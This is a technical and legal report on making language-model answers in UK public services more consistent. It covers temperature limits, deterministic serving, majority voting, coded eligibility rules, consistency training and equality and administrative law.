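Lowering the temperature used to be the easiest way to reduce run-to-run variation. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time at a temperature of 1, two runs disagree 18% of the time, and lowering the temperature to 0.5 cuts this to about 2%. But during 2025 and 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google stopped customers from changing the temperature on most of their new models. A public body can instead run a model on its own hardware, store approved answers or take a majority vote, though each takes more work.

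### The end of temperature controls

| Company | First models affected | What customers can set instead |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 (August 2025), with exceptions | Reasoning effort, output format |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) | Effort, output format |
| Google | Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite (July 2026) | Thinking level, output format |

GPT-5 rejected a temperature of 0.2 with the message "Only the default (1) value is supported", according to *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. OpenAI makes an exception when a model answers without reasoning first. Another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, lists GPT-5.2 as accepting a temperature setting when its reasoning effort is "none", which is the default according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* gives the same rule for the newer family. The strongest models it covers, GPT-6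 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, have no "none" setting, but the lighter GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna do. A public body could use one of these lighter models at a low temperature for simple questions, if tests show that it answers them correctly without reasoning.

When a model does reason, OpenAI also withholds the token probabilities. This rules out the method Fu and colleagues suggested for finding unstable answers with little computation.

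Anthropic made the change with Claude Opus 4.7, released on 16 April 2026 according to AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7*. Anthropic's own interface returns an error if a developer requests another temperature, as a developer complained in *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*. But OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many providers' models, ignores the setting. Google also ignores it on the first two models affected and plans to return an error on later ones. Ignoring the setting is worse than rejecting it, because a public body may believe that its service runs at temperature zero when it doesn't.

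The replacement settings do not remove sampling. Effort and thinking level control how much a model reasons before it answers. Reasoning is always on in Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* says the default effort is lower than on Opus 5, so it is safer to set the effort explicitly. An output format can restrict the model to "eligible" or "not eligible", but the model still chooses between them by sampling.

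Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.6 Flash* recommends using the thinking level and structured formats to control "output determinism". More reasoning may well lead a model to the same conclusion more often, but a public body would have to test this on its own questions. Google also suggests writing explicit rules into the system prompt, which is more promising because it could make the right answer more likely.

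Even the old setting, a temperature of zero, did not guarantee identical answers when a request was repeated. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that results at this setting "will not be fully deterministic".

### Deterministic serving

A public body that runs an open model on its own hardware controls the temperature and how the server does its arithmetic. It can therefore prevent the batch effects that gave Thinking Machines Lab 80 different texts from one prompt.

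The best-established way to reduce this variation is to use batch-invariant kernels. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a graphics chip, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. A batch-invariant kernel always splits up a long sum in the same way, so a citizen's message gets the same scores whether the server is handling one message or fifty.

vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running models, both offer a mode with such kernels. It slows down everyone. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 11 requests at once in SGLang, only one of which needed a reproducible answer. Switching on the deterministic mode cut the output from 931 tokens per second to 415.

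Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detent* that the software also chooses between kernels according to the batch, and two kernels can round the same sum differently. The deterministic modes avoid this by allowing only one, often slow, kernel for each operation. Detent keeps many of the fast kernels but fixes the choice between them before the service starts. The best choice depends on the traffic. In one test, settings tuned for short chats made the server about four times slower on long documents.

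LLM-42, a system built by Gond and colleagues, generates text at full speed and checks it afterwards. Suppose the server drafts "You will keep the scheme". The same model then recalculates these tokens together in a block of fixed size, so the additions always happen in the same order. If the check gives "still" after "You will", the software keeps "You will still", discards the rest of the draft and continues from there. Checking is fast because a model can process many existing tokens at once but has to generate new ones one by one. In a trial, more than half of the requests needed no correction.

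BlockLock, which Qi and colleagues published in November 2026, fixes the shape of the batch. For example, the server might always process four messages in four rows of equal length, filling any unused space with blanks. Each message then goes through the same additions whatever the other rows contain. *CoRun* (2026) works similarly, but it processes each prompt separately before the model starts writing. Qi and colleagues built their own version of CoRun, which took about three times as long as BlockLock.

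| Method | Measured cost | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant mode | SGLang: 24% to 36% less output. vLLM: more than twice the time | Slows every request |
| Detent | 4% to 17% more time per token | Needs tuning to the service's traffic |
| LLM-42 | 3% more time when 2% of requests use it | Cost rises with the share of requests |
| BlockLock | 5% to 7% more time | Batch size has to stay the same |

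These slowdowns were measured on different models, chips and workloads, so small differences between them mean little. Xin and colleagues measured much larger slowdowns for the deterministic modes, up to ten times the normal time per token, though the worst cases seem to come from overloaded servers. They also found that LLM-42 took four to five times as long as Detent when every request had to be reproducible. This comparison is the relevant one for a public service, which can hardly limit consistent answers to 2% of its users. BlockLock's figures come from fixed groups of four requests and exclude the time messages spend in a queue.

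A public body should also check that a deterministic mode works with its own model. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of each program's mode by comparing the scores for the same text under different conditions. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four versions produced identical scores every time. With Gemma 3 4B, all four failed some comparisons, and in one version changing the batch altered the scores in about a third of cases. Most such differences are too small to change a word. Their own program, also called Vosti, has a mathematical proof that the scores stay the same, but it is slower than SGLang's deterministic mode.

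A deterministic mode makes fairly little difference when the temperature is already zero. Xin and colleagues gave two models 1,319 maths problems under three levels of load, without a deterministic mode. The wording of the solution changed on 790 problems for one model and 484 for the other, but the final answer changed on only 33 and 16. Changes in 1% to 3% of answers are probably acceptable for a chatbot, at least if the alternative is a service that takes twice as long. The extra time is easier to justify for benefit decisions.

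### Storing approved answers

For common questions, an official can check an answer against the relevant rule and approve it once, and the service can then return it every time. This removes the variation caused by sampling. Saving the model's first answer also removes it, but nobody has checked that answer. If it is wrong, everyone who later types the same words will get the same wrong answer.

Few people type exactly the same words, so the service has to recognise different wordings of the same question. It can do this by comparing meanings, as GOV.UK Chat does when it searches for guidance. Suppose the service finds the approved answer for 80% of wordings, and for the rest the model writes a new answer that is right 90% of the time. Two parents with the same case but different wordings would then get different answers about 4% of the time, compared with 18% if the model wrote every answer.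 The remaining risk falls on people who write in unusual ways, so the tester should compare how often the service finds the approved answer for fluent and halting versions of a question.

Matching questions too loosely is more dangerous than matching them too strictly. Search software treats questions about incomes of £99,900 and £100,100 as almost identical, but only the parent with the lower income keeps Tax-Free Childcare. An approved answer should therefore give the rule ("You keep it unless your adjusted net income goes over £100,000") rather than a decision, unless separate software checks the figure. It also needs a link to the guidance it is based on, so that the service can withdraw the answer when the guidance changes.

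### Majority votes

Another option is to run the model several times on the same message and use the most common decision. If a single run gives a certain decision with probability p, the majority of five runs gives it with probability

p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²

as long as there are only two possible decisions and the runs are independent.

| Probability in one run | Probability with five votes | Disagreement rate, one run | Disagreement rate, five votes |
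|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.1% | 18.0% | 1.7% |
| 80% | 94.2% | 32.0% | 10.9% |
| 70% | 83.7% | 42.0% | 27.3% |
| 55% | 59.3% | 49.5% | 48.3% |

Voting works very well for cases that were already fairly stable and hardly at all for borderline ones. If a model reaches a decision 55% of the time, raising that to 99% would take more than 500 votes. Voting also favours the most common decision, whether or not it is correct. If a model gets a type of case right 40% of the time, taking the majority of five votes reduces this to 32%.

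A majority vote over five runs need not cost five times as much as a single run, because the service can stop as soon as three runs agree. This takes 3.3 runs on average when the model reaches the same decision 90% of the time, and 4.1 when it does so 55% of the time. The service should count votes by decision, and can then give the citizen the full text of one of the winning answers.

A close vote is also a useful sign that the model's decision is unstable. If the service sends every three-to-two split to an official, it will refer about 61% of requests for which the model gives the same decision in 55% of runs, but only 8% of those for which it does so in 90% of runs. However, chance would still determine which of two identical borderline applicants gets a human decision.

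Repeating the same prompt may not be the best use of extra runs. Didenko and colleagues cite an analysis in which going from one run to 20 raised a measure of reliability only from 0.347 to 0.365. They also describe a GPT-4 experiment in which varying the order of the options worked slightly better than extra repeats at the same cost. Voting across different wordings could also reduce sensitivity to phrasing, but a vote across three rewrites had little effect in Priest's complaint audit.

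### Same text, same answer

A deterministic service can still treat citizens unequally. It gives the same answer to everyone who sends the same text, but that answer may be an arbitrary choice among several the model could have given. A citizen who words the same question differently may get a different answer, chosen just as arbitrarily.

Making a model more decisive can even make its decisions differ more often between two wordings of the same request. The table shows how often two parents with the same case would get different decisions if they worded their requests differently.

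| Probability of "eligible" for each wording | One run each | Five votes each | Always the more probable decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 70% | 34% | 17% | 0% |
| 60% and 40% | 52% | 57% | 100% |

In the first row, both wordings make "eligible" more likely than not, so voting and determinism make the answers agree more often. In the second row, the probability of "eligible" is above 50% for one wording and below 50% for the other, so voting makes the answers agree less often. A service that always returned the more probable decision would approve every parent who used the first wording and refuse every parent who used the second.

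Voting or a lower temperature can also widen a gap between groups. If a model approves a borderline case 55% of the time for an accountant and 45% for a cleaner, taking the majority of five answers widens the gap from 10 percentage points to almost 19. A public body that introduces either should therefore repeat its paired tests, even if the service passed them before.

### Objections to determinism

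Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, argue that making a model's output deterministic hides uncertainty. If a model returns "eligible" in 55% of sampled runs, a deterministic service returns it every time, so an official who reruns the case can't see that the answer varies under sampling. Rare failures also become harder to find. A hundred sampled runs will probably include a harmful answer that appears in one run in 50, but a hundred deterministic runs repeat one answer.

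This argument is strong for testing but weaker for deciding what citizens should receive, since each of them usually sees only one answer and learns nothing from it about the model's uncertainty. Citizens mostly need stable meaning, which Joshi and colleagues themselves distinguish from identical text and from a stable range of answers.

Didenko and colleagues summarise Miller's argument that a temperature of zero can also make estimates of accuracy less precise. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, which gives a variance of 1/12. At a temperature of zero, the model always gets half of the questions right and the other half wrong, which raises the variance to 1/4. In a test of 300 questions, the margin of error would then be about 5.7 percentage points, however often the tester repeated the questions. With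 sampling and many repeats, it would fall to about 3.3 points.

Average accuracy can also shift. If the chance of a correct answer varies evenly across questions from one third to 1, the model is right two thirds of the time when it samples. At temperature zero, it is always right on three quarters of the questions. A tester who measured accuracy at temperature zero would overestimate the accuracy of a service that samples. Testing with the settings that citizens will get avoids this error, and additional sampled runs can help find uncertainty and rare failures.

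The main argument for determinism is that an official decision has to be reproducible on review. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) argues that nobody can audit a huge model by reading it, so an auditor has to check that the claimed inputs produce the claimed outputs. The paper is about how developers build models, but the point also applies to single decisions. If the saved input produces the saved answer again, a reviewer can change one fact, such as the income, and see whether the answer changes. If it produces a different answer, the reviewer can't tell whether the record is incomplete, the model has changed or the difference is due to chance.

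A service can sample at a temperature above zero and still reproduce its answers, as long as it records the seed and the arithmetic is deterministic. Xin and colleagues reproduced all 512 sampled answers exactly on each of three models, even when the other requests in the batch changed. A reviewer could use the original seed to check the record and then try a hundred other seeds to see how often the decision changes. But if every case has its own seed, two identical applicants can still get different decisions, even though each decision is reproducible.

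The provider may withdraw a hosted model before a reviewer can rerun the case. AWS guarantees Claude Opus 4.7 only until 16 April 2027, a year after its launch, and some appeals will take longer than that. The public body should therefore save the full input, the retrieved documents, the settings and every vote, so that the reviewer can at least check the answer against the rule.

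## Reducing variation by giving the model less to decide

Chance, wording and signs of who is writing can all affect a model's decision about whether a parent keeps Tax-Free Childcare. They have much less effect if the model only copies facts from the parent's message into a form and ordinary software applies the rule. The code that checks the income limit gives the same result for £99,900 every time.

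### Extract, confirm, apply

Such a service works in five steps.

1. The model fills in a form with a field for every material fact, and copies out the words in the message that support each entry.
2. Software finds the empty fields and asks a prepared question about each one.
3. The citizen checks the completed form and corrects any mistakes.
4. Software applies the rule to the confirmed facts.
5. The model explains the result.

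*Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) describes a useful check for the first step. Software searches the message for the words the model has quoted and rejects the entry if it can't find them. An empty field counts as unknown rather than "no".

Earlier designs gave the model more to decide. *Getting in the Door* (2024) describes a legal-aid experiment in which GPT-4-turbo received all the eligibility rules, judged whether the applicant qualified and could ask up to ten follow-up questions of its own. Two applicants who left out the same fact might therefore get different questions, which prepared questions prevent.

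Suppose two parents have the same finances as harrietking23, who posted on HMRC's forum. The first writes: "My salary is £100,000. I get health insurance worth £812.76 a year from my employer and pay £146.76 a month into a pension. Can I use Tax-Free Childcare?" The second writes: "on 100k, plus health cover thru work thats 812.76 for the year. 146.76 a month goes on pension. can we get the childcare money"

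| Field | First parent's words | Second parent's words | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | "salary is £100,000" | "on 100k" | £100,000 |
| Taxable benefits from work | "£812.76 a year" | "812.76 for the year" | £812.76 a year |
| Pension payments | "£146.76 a month" | "146.76 a month" | £146.76 a month |
| Salary is before pension payments | None | None | Unknown |

Both parents get the question "Is £100,000 your salary before or after your pension payments come out?" and both answer "before". The software multiplies the pension payment by 12 and calculates 100,000 + 812.76 − 1,761.12, or £99,051.64, ignoring any tax relief on the pension. If they meet the other conditions and have no other income, both can use the scheme. If both had answered "after", the figure would have been £100,812.76 and neither could have used it.

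### Where variation can still get in

Extraction is the weakest step. If the model recorded the second parent's pension payment as £146.76 for the whole year, the software would calculate an income of £100,666 and refuse the claim. The quote check would not catch the error, because "146.76" is in the message. The parent could spot it on the confirmation page, but some people will press "confirm" without reading. If the model misreads halting messages more often than fluent ones, outcomes will still depend on phrasing, and a gap between groups may remain. A tester can measure both effects by comparing the completed forms field by field, before and after confirmation.

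Some rules also contain open-textured terms, such as "reasonable" or "vulnerable", which have no fixed boundary. A housing form with the field "vulnerable: yes or no" would leave the whole decision to the model and hide it in the extraction step. It is better to record the relevant facts, such as a diagnosis or a need for help with dressing, and leave the judgement to an official or a separate step with written criteria.

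The explanation can contradict the decision. Handschuh and colleagues have software check that the explanation contains the decision word, but they warn that "not admitted" contains "admitted". Fixed sentences for the decision, amount and deadline are safer, and the model can write the text around them. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) reports that nobody had built a system of this kind to check whether the explanations agencies send people are legally adequate.

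Errors in the code affect everyone in the same situation, so consistency tests don't detect them. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) corrected a program that calculates US tax for a benchmark so that one line of the return could not fall below zero, which changed 27 of 300 answers.

Writing and maintaining the code is also the main cost. Models can draft it, and the Beeck Center's *The Digital Benefits Network and Massive Data Institute Experiment with AI* (2025) introduces four experiments with US benefit policies. In five trials by Handschuh and colleagues, a model turned one policy sentence into a rule that passed six hidden test cases, though two of the drafts first needed a correction. A whole benefit scheme is far harder to encode than one sentence, so people still have to check the code against the law.

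### Tests of models with coded rules

*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) reports the most informative test. The test gave models 100 invented cases under nine lightly edited sections of US tax law, and counted an answer as right only if it was correct to the nearest dollar. The table shows the number of right and wrong answers. The remaining cases got no answer, usually because the code failed to run or two runs disagreed.

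| Method | GPT-4.1 right | GPT-4.1 wrong | GPT-5 right | GPT-5 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model calculates the tax | 48 | 52 | 76 | 24 |
| Model turns the law and the case into code | 39 | 31 | 53 | 13 |
| People code the law, model codes the case | 87 | 8 | 86 | 9 |
| Same, but two runs must agree | 81 | 5 | 84 | 6 |

When the law was already in code, the weaker model did as well as the stronger one. In the last two rows, the models also saw five similar cases that people had coded, which may explain part of the improvement. These two models got fewer answers right when they also had to code the law than when they calculated the answer directly, although OpenAI's o3 improved from 56 to 75.

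Newer models still make many mistakes when they handle a whole case themselves. In DAPLab's *TaxLab*, a Columbia University benchmark with 55 invented US tax returns, models have to ask a simulated taxpayer for missing facts. Claude Opus 5.5 got every key field right in 64% of returns, the best of nine models. In Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), the best score for guidance on US food benefits was 77%. Neither benchmark compares these results with those of a model that only extracts facts for coded rules to apply, so they show the room for improvement but not how much coded rules would help.

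Coded rules help more when there are many rules to apply. Handschuh and colleagues tested a model on invented interviews in which it had to apply a rule to each answer. With up to 48 questions, the model did about as well alone as with coded rules, but with 96 questions the model alone was right in 31 of 60 interviews. The system that combined the model with coded rules was right in all 770 of its runs. In simulated medical phone calls, however, the model alone was right 274 times out of 280 and the combined system 243 times. The researchers traced the combined system's errors to one fault in how a model judged the callers' answers, and after they fixed it the system was right 278 times. A small model did worse with the quote check than without it (45% against 60%), because the check rejected correct values.

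*Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) found a similar pattern with nested exceptions, such as a rule that exempts veterans from needing a certificate unless some further condition applies. The strongest models got all 43 scenarios about a UK immigration language requirement right, but Claude Opus 4.6 got 7 of 68 wrong under an invented spacecraft law with more deeply nested exceptions. The software that the three developed for their company, Aethis, matched all 225 expected answers in the benchmark. However, it received the facts in structured form, so the test left out extracting them from text, the step where wording matters most.

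Coded rules do not always improve accuracy. *From Large Language Model Predicates to Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) reports that a system combining a language model with coded rules to check German-language procurement offers was about as accurate as other methods. But staff could trace each of its decisions to a rule and a piece of text, which would also help an official reviewing a refusal.

### Removing cues and rewriting messages

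A service can replace names with neutral labels before the model sees a message. This is easy and stops the model from reacting to the name. Other cues are harder to remove because they may carry material facts. "My wife's at home with the baby" signals the writer's likely gender, but it also shows that the writer has a partner who may not be working. Software should therefore change "wife" to "partner" instead of deleting it. Mentions of age and disability often have to stay.

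Removing only some of the cues can widen a gap. Tonneau and colleagues found that different cues for the same group can push answers in opposite directions. If a name raises a group's approval rate by two percentage points and dialect lowers it by three, removing the name increases the disadvantage from one point to three. A public body also needs to keep the original messages so that it can test for such gaps later.

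Dialect and tone run through the whole message, so removing them means rewriting it in a standard style. Priest's audit of bank complaints showed that such rewriting can reverse a gap instead of closing it, change a fact or hide a sign of distress.

A safer method is to extract the facts into a form first and have software generate a standard text from it. If two forms match, their texts are identical, so a model that has to judge whether someone is vulnerable gets the same input. This method loses any information the form has no field for, so the original message should stay in the file, where an official can read it.

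### Written criteria with examples

When a decision needs judgement, officials can write down the criteria and add examples of cases that meet them and cases that don't. For "vulnerable", they might list the kinds of evidence that matter and describe two similar applicants, only one of whom qualifies. Without such criteria, the model can apply a different standard on each run. In the medical test by Bellibatlu and colleagues, the least stable of six decisions was one for which the model had no criteria.

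Adding guidance to a prompt can reduce one kind of error and increase another. When Simpson and colleagues added guidance about exemptions to the prompt for their spacecraft law, wrongful refusals fell from seven to four, but wrongful approvals rose from none to 20. Accuracy dropped from 90% to 65%. A tester should therefore repeat the whole test after every change to the criteria, including the cases the model previously got right.

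If every vulnerable applicant in the examples given to the model is an elderly woman, the model may treat age and sex as criteria. Some services search for the examples most similar to each new case. If the search compares wording, two equivalent requests can get different examples. Choosing examples by the facts on the form avoids this.

### Sending unstable cases to an official

A service can refer a case to an official when two runs disagree or a material fact remains unknown. In the tax test by Jurayj and colleagues, requiring two GPT-4.1 runs to agree left nine more of the 100 cases for an expert, which avoided three wrong answers but lost six right ones. For GPT-5, the same requirement avoided three wrong answers and lost two right ones. Requiring GPT-4.1's direct calculation to match its coded version eliminated wrong answers but left 53 cases for the expert.

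Referring cases only when the model's answers disagree misses errors that the model makes every time. Simpson and colleagues ran Claude's seven failed spacecraft cases ten times each, and all 70 answers were wrong. A check for disagreement would have found none of these errors, although most had disappeared when the team repeated the test a month later. The model's stated confidence would not solve this either, and Handschuh and colleagues advise against using it to decide which cases to refer.

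Referral can also create a new gap between groups. If halting messages lead to more disagreement between runs, and so to more referrals, the people who write them will wait longer for a decision. The paired tests should therefore compare referral rates and waiting times as well as outcomes.

### Training for consistency

A public body that runs an open model can also train it to give equivalent requests the same answer. Several researchers have used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) for this. The model writes several answers to a group of prompts, and software gives each answer a reward R. The advantage of an answer is

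A = (R − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, used pairs of prompts that differed only in gender, such as a question about colleges that ended with "I am a boy" or "I am a girl". They rewarded answers for containing a lot of information and for containing equally much in both versions. Their measure of information was Shannon entropy,

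H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where p(v) is the share of the answer's symbols that are v. The table shows the average entropy of answers from Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model.

| Questions | Male, before | Female, before | Male, after | Female, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 4.56 | 4.62 | 4.56 | 4.56 |
| Investment | 4.35 | 4.56 | 4.45 | 4.48 |

The gaps shrank, but neither was statistically significant before training (p = 0.07 and p = 0.16). Among the 51 individual questions, the gap was significant for three before training and two afterwards, about as many as chance alone would produce.

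Entropy is also a poor measure of whether two answers agree, which is the main concern for a public service. "Apply now, not later" and "Apply later, not now" contain the same symbols and so have the same entropy, but they give opposite advice. Prabhune and colleagues acknowledge that entropy may not capture everything users mean by consistency.

*Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) compares the text of the answers instead. Its training method rewards each answer for sharing word sequences with answers to other wordings of the question, and for accuracy where the right answer is known. The trained models became more consistent without becoming less accurate. Shared word sequences are an imperfect measure of consistency, since "you are eligible" and "you are not eligible" have most of their words in common.

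The same study measured how much of the inconsistency came from the search for documents. Across six sets of questions, the average overlap between the documents found for two wordings of the same question was 27% to 52%. (If each search returns five documents and three are the same, the overlap is three out of seven different documents, or 43%.) Giving the model the same documents for every wording raised its consistency score from 78 to 89 on one set and from 48 to 70 on another. For a service like GOV.UK Chat, improving the search may therefore help as much as retraining the model.

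A model can be trained to answer more consistently without being given the correct answers. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) trains a model towards its own most common answer across several wordings of the same request, and the improvement carried over to prompt formats not used in training. But if the most common answer is wrong, the training will spread it to wordings that used to get the right one.

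Demir, Shen and colleagues (October 2026) found in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* that ordinary training for helpfulness widened differences between answers to prompts about Black and White people, and about women and men. This was partly because the reward model, which scores answers during training, gave an identical answer a higher score when the prompt mentioned a White or male person. They tested four remedies, all of which slowed the growth of the differences but did not prevent it. The best one swapped words such as "she" and "he", then scored both sets of answers under the same prompt. One of the four did well on yes-or-no tests but added irrelevant remarks about race or gender to longer answers, so testers should check both formats.

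Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained two small models to ignore hints such as "I believe the answer is B". All four training methods reduced the influence of wrong hints, but they reduced the influence of correct hints about as much, so the models had learned to ignore hints whether or not they were right. All the training hints came before the question. When a hint came at the end of the prompt, two of the methods removed less than a tenth of the errors it caused. A model trained to ignore a name in a greeting might therefore still react to one in a signature.

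A public body that tries consistency training should run its positive controls again afterwards, because training a model to ignore a change of name may also make it less responsive to a change of income.

### Choosing a technique

| Technique | Variation it mainly reduces | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature, deterministic serving | Run-to-run | Own hardware, slower answers | Repeats an arbitrary answer |
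| Stored approved answers | Run-to-run, some phrasing | Officials' time, updates | Misses unusual wordings |
| Majority vote | Run-to-run | Several runs per request | Widens some gaps |
| Extract, confirm, apply | Run-to-run, phrasing, cues, history | Coding and maintaining the rules | Misread fact, or a coding error that affects every similar case |
| Removing cues | Names and other explicit cues | Low | Deletes a material fact, leaves dialect |
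| Standard-style rewriting | Phrasing, dialect | An extra model call and fact checks | Changes a fact, hides distress |
| Written criteria with examples | Run-to-run and phrasing, where a rule needs judgement | Experts' time, full retests | Replaces one kind of error with another |
| Referral to an official | Run-to-run | Officials' time, delay | Misses errors the model always makes |
| Consistency training | Phrasing, cues | Training data and a model that can be retrained | Ignores useful information |

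## Applying equality and administrative law

Whatever techniques a public body uses, some equivalent requests will still get different answers. Whether that is lawful depends on the cause of the difference as well as its size. Suppose a public body uses a language model to decide applications for hardship payments, which it may grant but doesn't have to. When it tests the model, it finds three things.

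- Random difference: when testers send the same application twice, the decision changes 4% of the time.
- Group gap: when they change only the name, applicants with Black African names get the payment 1.5 percentage points less often than applicants with White British names.
- Articulacy advantage: fluent applications succeed three points more often than halting ones that state the same facts.

Different legal rules apply to each finding. Courts have hardly begun to rule on the use of language models in public decisions, so most legal arguments have to start from older cases about officials, formulas and simpler software.

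### When the rule has one right answer

Public bodies have discretion over hardship payments but not over Tax-Free Childcare. A parent who expects an income of £99,900 and meets the other conditions is entitled to it. If a model approves one such parent and refuses another, the refusal is wrong, and the refused parent can ask HMRC for a review and then appeal to a tribunal. They only have to prove the facts of their own case, so they don't need to know that anyone else got a different answer.

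A mistake in one person's favour doesn't entitle anyone else to the same treatment. If the model wrongly approves a parent who expects an income of £100,100, another parent with that income can't demand approval too. The UK Supreme Court cites an earlier case about compensation for wrongful convictions, in which Lord Bingham held that an assessor need not follow a previous award that the assessor thought mistaken. EU and German courts take the same view.

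Rules about consistency therefore matter most where the law leaves a choice, and for people who never receive a decision they could appeal against.

### No general right to equal treatment in the UK

The leading British case on consistency is *R (Gallaher) v Competition and Markets Authority*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2018. The Office of Fair Trading, then the competition regulator, had penalised several companies over tobacco prices after they agreed to settle early. It had assured one of them, TM Retail, that TM Retail would benefit if other companies appealed successfully. When other companies won their appeals, the regulator repaid TM Retail's penalty but refused to repay Gallaher and Somerfield, which had received no such assurance.

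The two companies lost. The UK Supreme Court said that domestic law "does not recognise equal treatment as a distinct principle of administrative law". Consistency is desirable but not an absolute rule. An applicant who complains of unequal treatment has to rely on an established ground, usually irrationality or legitimate expectation.

An unexplained difference in treatment can be irrational. In one case the court discusses, a wages board set a lower minimum wage for people who harvest crops by hand, but left out mushroom pickers. Mushroom growers challenged the exclusion. The judge found no lawful reason for the distinction and held it irrational.

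A random difference resembles the mushroom rule in that nobody can give a reason for it. But the growers could point to the words of an order, while a refused applicant sees only one decision, and its stated reasons may be sensible. The applicant also has to prove that the decision is irrational, and the best evidence would be repeat runs of the saved application. If it is approved in 55 of 100 runs, the stated reasons can hardly explain why the original run refused it. In judicial review, public bodies have a duty of candour towards the court, which should make it difficult to withhold such results. No British court seems to have decided whether a decision that depends on random sampling is irrational.

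Discretion allows two officials to weigh the same facts differently, and a court will usually accept both decisions if both are reasonable. Discretion less clearly excuses variation caused by chance, because a public body that lets a random number settle a close case has arguably not exercised its discretion at all. But complete consistency can also be unlawful. In *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1970), the House of Lords accepted that a body with discretion may adopt a rule, provided that it stays willing to listen to someone with something new to say. Replacing discretion over hardship payments with a coded rule that allows no exceptions could therefore break the law.

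Applicants are in a stronger position when a public body has told its staff how to handle cases. In *Mandalia v Home Secretary* (2015), a student sent bank statements covering 22 days instead of the required 28. Caseworkers had an internal instruction to ask for missing statements of this kind, but the caseworker refused the visa without asking. The Supreme Court held the refusal unlawful. The same argument could help a citizen if a model refused their application because a fact was missing and the body's instructions were to ask for it.

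A promise of equal treatment can also support an applicant's case. In *Gallaher*, the regulator had told the companies it would treat them equally, and the court accepted that this created a legitimate expectation. But that expectation did not entitle them to their money back. A public body that advertises "the same answer for everyone" should expect applicants to hold it to that, though a court might give them little more than a fresh decision.

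### Discrimination under the Equality Act

The Equality Act 2010 prohibits discrimination based on protected characteristics such as race, sex, age and disability, in public services as well as in formal decisions. Discrimination takes two main forms under the Act. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination means applying to everyone a practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim.

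A gap that appears when only the name changes looks like direct race discrimination, which a public body can't justify. British courts do not require a bad motive. But a court would have to decide whether a model whose answers change with the name treats the applicant worse "because of" race, and whether a difference of 1.5 points across thousands of tests shows that this happened to one particular person, and neither point is settled.

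Indirect discrimination suits a statistical gap better. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), ethnic minority and older civil servants passed a promotion test less often than other candidates, and nobody could explain why. The Supreme Court held that the claimants did not have to. This should help people who challenge a language model, since its developers often can't explain its results either. The public body would then have to justify using the model, which would be hard if a practical alternative, such as extracting the facts and applying coded criteria, had a smaller gap.

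The Act also divides the burden of proof. A claimant first has to prove facts from which a court could conclude that discrimination occurred, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Royal Mail v Efobi* in 2021. The claimant then wins unless the public body shows that it did not discriminate. A careful paired test could supply those first facts, but citizens rarely have access to the system. British law has no four-fifths ratio or other fixed threshold, so it is unclear whether a difference of half a percentage point would be enough.

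The Act largely does not cover the advantage that articulate people have, because it does not protect education or social class. A claimant has to connect their disadvantage to a protected characteristic. For example, a Polish applicant might show that the model does worse with messages from non-native speakers, which could be indirect race discrimination. Someone with severe dyslexia may count as disabled. Service providers have to anticipate disabled users' needs and make reasonable adjustments, so a public body should deal with the problem before anyone complains.

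### The duty to find out

The public sector equality duty in section 149 of the Act also requires British public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. In *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020), the Court of Appeal explained what the duty requires when a public body uses software that it did not build. South Wales Police had tried out live facial recognition, which compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist. The claimant successfully argued that the police had never properly checked whether the software was biased, though he did not allege that it was.

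The police relied on several defences that a public body with a chatbot might also try. One was human review, which required two people, including at least one officer, to agree before the police acted on a match. The Court of Appeal held that this was not enough, because people make mistakes too and the review gave the police no information about bias in the software.

A police officer had also examined 290 alerts, of which 208 were false. He found that 98.5% of the false alerts concerned white people and concluded that he had seen no bias. But nobody knew how many people of each group had walked past the cameras. If the 205 false alerts for white people came from 100,000 faces and the other three came from 500, the error rate would have been almost three times as high for everyone else as for white people. Complaints about a chatbot have the same weakness, because they don't show how many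 people in each group got an answer.

The manufacturer had refused to disclose its training data for commercial reasons. The court found this understandable but held that the police still had their own duty, which they could not delegate. The police could have satisfied themselves directly or through independent verification. It made no difference that this was a trial, and the judges considered it, if anything, more important to gather evidence before or during one.

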